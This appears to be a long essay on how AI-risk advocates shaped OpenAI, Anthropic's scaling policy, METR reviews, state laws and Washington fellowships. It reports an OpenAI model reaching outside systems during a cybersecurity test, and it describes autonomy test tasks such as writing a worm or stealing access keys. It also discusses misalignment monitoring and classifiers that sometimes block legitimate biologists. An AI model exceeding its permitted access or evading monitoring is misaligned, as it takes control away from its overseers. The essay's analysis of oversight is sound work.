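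In October Altman suggested a safety board, starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Both proposals seem to come directly from the argument about loss of control. They also gave the power to block a release to the people who were driving the technology's development.

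That November, Musk offered to take time away from SpaceX and Tesla, writing that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief". Because the message was private, it is much stronger evidence that fear helped to move him than anything he said later in court, although he may have wanted to impress Altman. But part of his fear was that Hassabis would have AGI. In the same exchange, he wanted to call the laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

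Musk's money mattered too. The other founders had planned to raise $100 million, but he told them to announce $1 billion to avoid looking hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever others did not provide. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors.

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit that would advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, with no need to make money. Musk largely drafted the opening paragraphs, which did not mention extinction. He had told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. Reporters still noticed the fear of AI. Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, asked readers whether the idea of machines dominating humankind frightened them, and answered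 "Me neither."

Some of the people who took the danger most seriously disliked OpenAI's plan from the start. Six days after the launch, the blog *Slate Star Codex*, the forerunner of *Astral Codex Ten*, published an essay arguing that giving powerful AI to everybody could be very dangerous. An acquaintance sent it to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues on 2 January 2016. Ilya Sutskever, a scientist OpenAI had hired from Google, replied that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AGI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". The criticism had reached the founders within three weeks, and they conceded part of it but did not change their plan.

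### What the trial added

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took investment from Microsoft. In 2024 Musk sued, accusing OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman, Altman and Microsoft of betraying the original mission. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026.

Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes Musk as saying that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "speciesist", a person who unfairly prefers his own species. By Musk's account, he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had said that would be fine so long as AI survived. This is a litigant's memory of a private quarrel, and sources disagree about when it happened. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson puts it at a party in 2013, while The New York Times puts it at one in July 2015. If the newspaper is right, Musk had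 already agreed to Altman's plan before the quarrel, so the quarrel can't be why he agreed. On either date, it doesn't explain why Altman sent the first email.

Musk also testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said the meeting was about AI safety. Savitt argued that Musk cared at least as much about profit as about safety, and that his worries grew whenever somebody else was in charge. He did not attack Musk's view of the dangers of AGI. Musk conceded that his own AI company, xAI, exists to make money.

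Altman's testimony was similar. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports him saying that Musk pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and wanted control to pass to his children after his death. Documents support part of this account. An ownership table from September 2017 gave Musk 51.2% of a proposed company and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each. That month, Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis might create "an AGI dictatorship", and told him that the structure he wanted would let him become a dictator himself.

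The struggle of 2017 does little to show whether Musk was motivated by fear or by a desire for power. Someone who wanted power for its own sake would demand control of AGI, but so would someone who sincerely believed that AGI in the wrong hands could kill everyone and trusted only himself with it. OpenAI has publicised Musk's proposal in November 2015 for an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. That proposal counts a little more against his later claim that only people without a profit motive could build AGI safely.

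OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict on 18 May and dismissed his claims, so the court never decided who was right about the founders' motives. Musk's lawyers reserved the right to appeal, but according to Tom's Hardware the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact.

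### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman said that Yudkowsky had "got many of us interested in AGI", had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly any respectable people discussed the subject, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

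The post is direct testimony from the man who made the decision, but Altman had reasons to write it whether or not it was true. Yudkowsky was by then a prominent critic of OpenAI, and thanking him for speeding up AGI was a good way to tease him. Altman also gave this kind of credit freely. In the same month he texted Musk, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you", in a message that came out before the trial and is quoted by Fortune (2026). Both statements could be true, since a project can need several people, but the text to Musk makes the post about Yudkowsky weaker evidence. Neither Altman's May proposal nor his June plan mentions Yudkowsky.

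The table compares the links in both chains. It leaves out how important each one was.

| Claim | Evidence from the time | Later recollection |
|---|---|---|
| Legg knew Yudkowsky's ideas before DeepMind | Legg's blog comments of 2008 | Not needed |
| Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel | Only that they spoke at the same event | Mallaby's account |
| The founders obtained safety terms from Google | Press reports of an ethics board | Mallaby's account of the full terms |
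| Bostrom's book reached Altman before OpenAI | Altman's post of February 2015 | Not needed |
| Fear of AI moved Musk to back OpenAI | His email of November 2015 | His testimony in 2026 |
| Page's insult led to OpenAI | None among the exhibits Field lists | Musk's testimony |
| Yudkowsky was critical to the decision to start OpenAI | None in the May and June emails | Altman's post of 2023 |

The influence of the written arguments is better documented than that of the personal introductions. Bostrom's influence on Altman is easier to establish than Yudkowsky's, but Yudkowsky deserves some credit for Bostrom's book, which drew on years of discussion between the two.

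Yudkowsky does not want credit for OpenAI. He has written that its launch damaged humanity's chances of survival so badly that nothing else Musk had done could make up for it. In his view, the people worried about AI had begun to cooperate, and Musk shifted the question to who should own the dangerous technology. By the measure of preference attainment, OpenAI is a failure for Yudkowsky, though it may also be his largest effect on the world if Altman is telling the truth about his role in its founding.

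### Did the warnings speed up the race?

To explain why superintelligence would be dangerous, the doomers had to argue that it was possible, perhaps soon, and that it would be the most powerful technology ever made. Those claims also made it attractive to build. Some readers took in only the claims and not the warning. Others, like Altman, believed the warning too and concluded that careful people should build it first. Once they had started a laboratory, everyone else had a reason to hurry.

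The founders' emails show that they were hurrying to compete with DeepMind almost from the first day. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". By January 2018, he thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without drastic action, and the search for more money led OpenAI to create a for-profit arm. Several OpenAI researchers later left, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic, another competitor.

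This competition also seems to have changed what the public got and when. According to TBPN Digest's summary of Mallaby, Google had working chatbots in 2022 but held them back because it worried that their errors would hurt its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google felt obliged to follow. Without OpenAI, Google would probably have waited longer, though we can only guess how long because another company might have released a chatbot in the meantime.

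Defenders of the founders reply that these laboratories, or others like them, would have been founded anyway. Google had begun a large neural network project in 2011. In 2012 Hinton, Sutskever and a colleague used a neural network to win an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and the big technology companies began competing to hire people who could build one. Facebook opened its laboratory in 2013 under LeCun, whose interest in AI did not depend on warnings about extinction. Google researchers, not OpenAI's, invented the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. Musk and Altman were also ambitious and liked to work on whatever seemed most important, so they would probably have taken up AI without the warnings.

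This reply is strong for AI in general but weaker for companies that aimed at AGI. In 2010 almost nobody would fund such a company, and DeepMind's founders found someone who would at a MIRI conference. In 2015 OpenAI's founders justified it mainly as a counterweight to DeepMind. Without DeepMind, they would have had much less reason to start OpenAI, at least that year. The warnings most likely brought the race for AGI forward by some years, though no one can reliably say how many.

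The founders' other defence is that people who fear the risk will run a laboratory better than people who don't. This has some merit if, as their first defence holds, someone was going to build AGI soon anyway. A founder who fears the risk is better than a careless one, but not better than having no AGI company for another five years. DeepMind's founders asked for limits on weapons, and OpenAI's wanted a board that could block a release. In 2017 researchers at the two companies, among them Christiano, Amodei and Legg, jointly published a method for training AI on human judgments of its behaviour. The method became a standard way to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which also made them much easier to sell.

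Facebook is a rough comparison. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, called fears of AI far-fetched in 2016, and from 2023 the company, by then named Meta, gave away powerful models for anyone to download and alter. Many doomers consider that reckless because nobody can recall a model once it is out. But fear of AI did not settle which policy was safer. In 2015 Musk and Altman, who were afraid of AI, had favoured spreading the technology as widely as possible and had called that the safe course.

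Their safeguards also proved weak. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days after employees and investors revolted. Musk had begun to doubt the nonprofit form by December 2016, a year after the launch. He wrote to colleagues at another of his companies that it might have been the wrong choice, because DeepMind was moving very fast and at OpenAI the "sense of urgency is not as high".

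## Anthropic and the companies' written safety commitments

Anthropic's founders had already worked, and in some cases lived, with the people who warned about AI. Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela had run its safety and policy teams. They left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic early in 2021. Dario Amodei says they left because they had their own idea of how to build AI safely and saw little point in arguing with somebody else's. He denies that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft.

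Much of Anthropic's early money came from people who shared its founders' fear of AI catastrophe. Tallinn led a $124 million funding round in May 2021, joined by Moskovitz and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then the most famous young donor in effective altruism, led a $580 million round, with about $500 million coming from his own companies. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Its bankruptcy administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

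Anthropic would probably have found money without these investors. Its founders had worked on GPT-3, the most capable language model of its day, and other researchers who left the big laboratories in 2022 raised large sums from ordinary venture capitalists. Venture capitalists might have pressed Anthropic harder for an early product.

The best evidence of how close these circles were predates Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy and was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky married her and joined Anthropic in 2025. Christiano was among the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. So was Zach Robinson, who then ran the American arm of a leading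 effective altruist charity.

Nobody seriously disputes these facts, but people disagree about how to label them. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term effective altruism and thought it a bit outdated, which some effective altruists found disingenuous. After Bankman-Fried's conviction, any company had good reason to avoid the label. The label matters less than whether the advocates' ideas changed what Anthropic did, and one of those ideas is unusually easy to trace.

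### From a proposal to a policy

Christiano had left OpenAI too, and in 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit. Its evaluations group, ARC Evals, tested whether AI models could do dangerous things such as copying themselves to new computers and earning money to keep running. The group became independent in December 2023 and took the name METR.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that a company should decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its current protections, and should stop if a model reaches one of them before better protections are ready. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon, for example, the company would need safeguards that reliably kept users from getting that help, and security good enough to keep thieves from copying the model. It could not deploy the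 model, even to its own staff, without the safeguards, or build more models with such abilities without the security.

METR expected this to appeal both to people who wanted to halt AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. Nobody would have to stop if the dangerous abilities never came. METR thought a policy might require an indefinite pause for an AI that could cause human extinction. It credited Christiano with much of the content, and Karnofsky and a colleague with help on the framing and language.

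When Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, it credited a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were still developing. ARC Evals published its proposal a week later. Anthropic (2023) described the company's commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework, and Anthropic wrote in the accompanying announcement that the framework had "inspired our approach". This is close to conclusive evidence of influence, because the company gave the credit at the time, in the policy itself, to a nonprofit with no power over it. However, naming an outside expert also makes a safety policy look more independent.

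The evidence shows that the advocates supplied the design of Anthropic's safety policy, but not that they persuaded anyone of the danger. Amodei and Christiano had worked together for years and already shared a fear of AI catastrophe. Anthropic would surely have had some safety policy without Christiano's group, since two months before releasing this one it had joined six other companies in promising the White House to test models before release. But that promise set no thresholds in advance and included no rule for stopping, and Christiano's group probably added both.

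### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic modelled its scheme on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) covered the models of the time. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs that it could replicate on its own. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

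Anthropic promised to test for those thresholds every three months, and each time a model in training had grown fourfold in "effective compute", a measure that counts better methods as well as more computing power. For autonomy it listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to build a fake copy of Anthropic's own service in order to steal customers' access keys. In another, it had to write a worm that would spread through poorly protected machines on a test network. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the warning level if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic deliberately set that level low, aiming for a sixfold margin in effective compute between the warning and the real danger.

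Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have security that criminals would be unlikely to defeat and that even a state could defeat only at significant expense. It could deploy the model only if world-class experts attacked the model's protections for dozens of hours per subject and failed to get seriously dangerous help.

If the alarm went off before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the model was close to the next level, training could not resume until the measures were in place. If it had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

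Anthropic chose the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results itself. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, the level for much more dangerous systems, but promised to do so before it trained an ASL-3 model.

### The spread to other companies

OpenAI was already working on its own version, the Preparedness Framework, by late October 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*. It published a first draft that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) writes that its example encouraged both companies to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That timing is fair for OpenAI, but DeepMind took eight months.

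Before the AI safety summit it hosted in November 2023, the British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and "responsible capability scaling" came first on its list of topics. It is therefore hard to say whether OpenAI was following Anthropic or responding to the British request. The influence of METR's idea is easier to see, because Anthropic and the British government had both drawn on it.

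On 21 May 2024, at a second AI summit, held in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to name the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and several signatories missed the deadline. Still, within a year a small nonprofit's proposal had become the stated policy of most of the leading developers, including Meta, whose leaders did not share the doomers' fears.

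### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic kept revising its policy. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Tightened or added | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research; written reports on abilities and safeguards | Early signs of self-replication no longer trigger ASL-3; tests every six months instead of three; no fixed sixfold margin |
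| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | The promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing of substance | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular public risk reports, a roadmap of safety goals, and outside review in some cases | The promise to pause regardless of what competitors do |
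| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust may demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers | Nothing of substance |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose every redaction in a public risk report | Only 200 or more employees, not all regular staff, must see the unredacted report |

Some of the loosening was sensible. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it admitted to small lapses, including a set of tests that it finished three days late, and blamed rules that rushed its staff into worse tests. Anthropic also dropped self-replication as an automatic trigger, which mattered more because it weakened the part of the policy closest to the doomers' argument about loss of control. The new threshold for automated AI research partly made up for this, since it addresses the "intelligence explosion" that Good described in 1965.

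The promise to pause lasted until 2026. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it told the British government that this was perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". The wording changed in 2024, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

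In February 2026 Anthropic split the policy into two parts. One lists what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The other lists stricter measures that it thinks the whole industry should take, but Anthropic now writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is ahead of everyone else in building a highly capable model, though this promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe, in which case Anthropic must match them. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but does not commit to doing so.

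In a 2023 footnote, Anthropic refused to count other companies' models when measuring the danger of its own, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". But its 2026 policy allows it to defend going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk others already impose. If that argument plays a major role, both the board and the Trust must approve the report containing it.

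In 2023, METR asked what would happen if cautious companies slowed down while others rushed forward, and suggested an escape clause. A company could continue after it had exhausted its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation, but it would have to tell its staff, board and the government openly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic has kept part of this by promising to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. But METR meant the clause for an emergency, whereas Anthropic's ordinary rules take competitors' behaviour into account.

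### Whether the promises held anything back

Anthropic's clearest delay of a release came before it had a written safety policy. It had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared. Amodei has said that Anthropic wanted more time for safety work and did not want to start a race. The company may also have had commercial doubts, but the decision fits the fears its founders had expressed. Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer chatbots as a result.

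The first real test of the policy came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model passed the biological weapons threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards the same day it released the model. These included classifiers, which are separate AI programs that read the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. The policy therefore limited what people could do with the model, but there is no public evidence that it changed the release date.

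Anthropic calls the policy an "internal forcing function" and says it developed the classifiers to comply. The claim is self-serving but plausible, because classifiers cost money and sometimes block legitimate biologists, and Anthropic had named automated detection as an ASL-3 requirement 20 months earlier. The timing of version 2.2 reflects less well on the company. Eight days before declaring that it met the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its security had to stop. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risks in question.

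The safeguards did not fully work. According to a blog post on security, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company later disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A company that means to keep a safety promise can still fail to do so for months without noticing, and outsiders learn of the failure only if the company tells them.

Anthropic's most dramatic restriction had little to do with the policy. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks, and Anthropic stated in the technical report published with the model that the policy had not required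 the restriction. Anthropic has kept this approach. Its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 describes one underlying model that anyone can use as Fable, with strong safeguards, and that vetted organisations in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply to use as Mythos.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had mentioned limiting access to vetted users, so that planning may have helped the company handle Mythos. But its leaders also feared what AI could do, and would probably have been cautious with it even without a written policy. Such caution comes from an older kind of influence, through the convictions of the founders and staff.

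I know of no run that the promise to pause ever stopped.

When Anthropic withdrew the commitment, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue, "has not yet arisen".

### METR as reviewer

Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the danger from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" in February. It based this rating partly on claims that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known misbehaviour could do little harm, and that severe misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

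METR reviewed that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their agreement that the risk was low is not very reassuring, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

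Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review and did neither. It was less open about its research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but readers have to take METR's word for the conclusion.

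METR based its October review on Anthropic's risk report alone, but for the November studies it also saw extensive non-public data. Anthropic had announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get company computers, desks and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team (Akinai 2026, a Japanese news report). Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with METR and three other organisations in November (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

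METR, which designed the idea behind these commitments in 2023, now helps check how companies carry them out. Few others have the skill to do it. But METR comes from the same small circle as the people it reviews, and it needs their consent for access. Leading figures in the field once shared a house, and Anthropic's policy sensibly bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there.

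### OpenAI's rules of 2026

OpenAI tightened its rules after an unreleased model reached outside computer systems during an internal cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI then restricted its models' network access and began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. The new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

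On 1 September, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for the first time, in *Path to Astra*. It said that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Crossing that threshold obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, and it later released the model with them, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4.

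OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, collects the company's new rules for three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to the public. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. Training now takes place without a live internet connection, and the system automatically stops the job if monitors detect that a model has got online. When staff order a halt, a research job must stop producing output within 35 seconds.

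The frameworks of 2023 dealt mostly with what customers might do with a finished model. These rules treat a model as a possible danger while it is still in training, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Bostrom had warned about. But OpenAI had known their arguments since its founding without taking these precautions, so the incident and OpenAI's two pauses in training that summer and autumn explain the timing better than those arguments do. The advocates contributed ideas that were ready to use in the response. One was the "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power had used safety cases long before AI researchers borrowed them, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star".

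### Published frameworks become a legal duty

California lawmakers took up the idea early. METR's September 2023 proposal cited a press release in which a California state senator discussed responsible scaling. The following year Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

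Wiener followed with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Since January 2026, AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have had to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, which is the doomers' central worry. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

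Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and insisted on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident.

The voluntary frameworks made these laws easier to pass, since legislators could ask companies to do what most of them claimed to be doing already. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, also treats the frameworks as a foundation for the laws. Anthropic supported SB 53, which added little burden because the company had already had a published framework for two years. The result was a partial success for the advocates, who had wanted the power to stop a dangerous release but got laws requiring companies to publish their commitments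 and keep them.

That duty has a large gap, because SB 53 does not set the level at which a company must stop, and a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Companies have also begun to separate what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its own legal version, published in May 2026, explains that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A state can fine a company for breaking the legal document, but it may not be able to do so for the more ambitious voluntary one.

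### The quarrel over voluntary promises

Some people who worried about AI distrusted these policies from the start. In 2023 a critic quoted in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* objected to the name because "responsible scaling" implies that a company can scale responsibly and that continuing to scale is the default. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, replied in *RSPs are pauses done right* that pause campaigners had no coherent policy, whereas RSPs would stop development when tests showed it was necessary.

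The February 2026 rewrite seriously weakened Hubinger's defence. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any laboratory's safety promises worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic could not keep one.

Anthropic gave several reasons. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The policy itself argued that if one developer stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In its announcement of the rewrite, Anthropic added that the tests were less decisive than it had expected. Its models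 passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not call them safe, but the results were too weak to convince anyone else that the models were dangerous. It also said that the highest level of security might be impossible without government help. Anthropic said it could have kept its promise by defining the later levels so loosely that it would always comply, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

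Anthropic deserves some credit for withdrawing the promise openly rather than quietly. But it could have made the same argument about competitors in 2023, when it made the promise anyway and won praise for it. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to keep it. The argument about competitors is also the one Altman made to Musk in 2015, that careful people should not hold back if others will build AI anyway.

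Anthropic's reasoning implies that the remedy is for everyone to slow down together, and Amodei called for this in September 2026, shortly before the White House accord. Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before.

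## Funded fellows, think tanks and the chip export controls

Companies can't withdraw a government's rules the way Anthropic withdrew its own promises. In 2019, more than four years before Anthropic published its policy, donors who feared AI began paying for research and staff close to the US government. The best test of what that money achieved is the export controls of October 2022, which cut China off from the best AI chips. People from the institutions the donors funded went on to work on those controls.

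### CSET and RAND

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security. Open Philanthropy added about $39 million in 2021. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In 2007 he had published a paper called *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*.

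CSET's analysts counted Chinese doctoral students, traced the suppliers of chip factories and read the Chinese army's purchase records. They wrote little about human extinction, so officials of either party could use their work without accepting Yudkowsky's warnings about AI.

In July 2022 Matheny became head of RAND, a research institute that has advised the US military since the 1940s. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. This was a small part of RAND's income, which comes mainly from government contracts, but grants leave researchers freer than contracts do to choose their questions. That autumn RAND staff helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Matheny told an internal meeting in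 October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" as well as the coming order. He may have exaggerated to praise his staff, though he was not speaking to outsiders.

Smaller groups followed. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several well-funded newcomers that year, most of them linked to effective altruism. Some wanted limits on developing advanced models.

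### The Horizon fellowship

Remco Zwetsloot, who had led CSET's research on the AI workforce, noticed while recruiting there that people who understood the technology rarely had policy experience, which made them risky to hire. His solution was a fellowship that trains such people and pays them to work in government. Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and provided nearly $3 million for its first class in 2022. It then became an independent nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

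In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot describes how the Horizon fellowship works. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks in how Washington operates. They then talk to congressional offices, agencies and think tanks until a fellow and a host agree on a match. Horizon pays the salary for a year or two, and the fellow and the host decide what the fellow works on. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay for staff in this way.

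The fellowship was little known outside Washington before Politico investigated it in October 2023. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy's money was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, on the House Science Committee and on the Senate Commerce Committee.

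The programme has grown since. By about autumn 2025, Horizon had placed fellows in the White House and in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, according to the Washington Examiner. In a job advertisement early in 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training 35 more, its largest class. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reprints Horizon's July call for applicants, gives the total as more than 100 fellows and alumni. More than 90% of the alumni had gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government. An ordinary fellow now earns $130,000, up from $105,000 in 2023, and a new senior grade pays at least $190,000. Horizon also runs a faster programme that places experienced people in the executive branch.

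Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, compiled from tax filings. The largest, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Almost $14 million came through two organisations that pass on money from donors the filings do not name, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the total came from people worried about AI catastrophe. At least one supporter, the Lonsdale family fund, belongs to a conservative investor.

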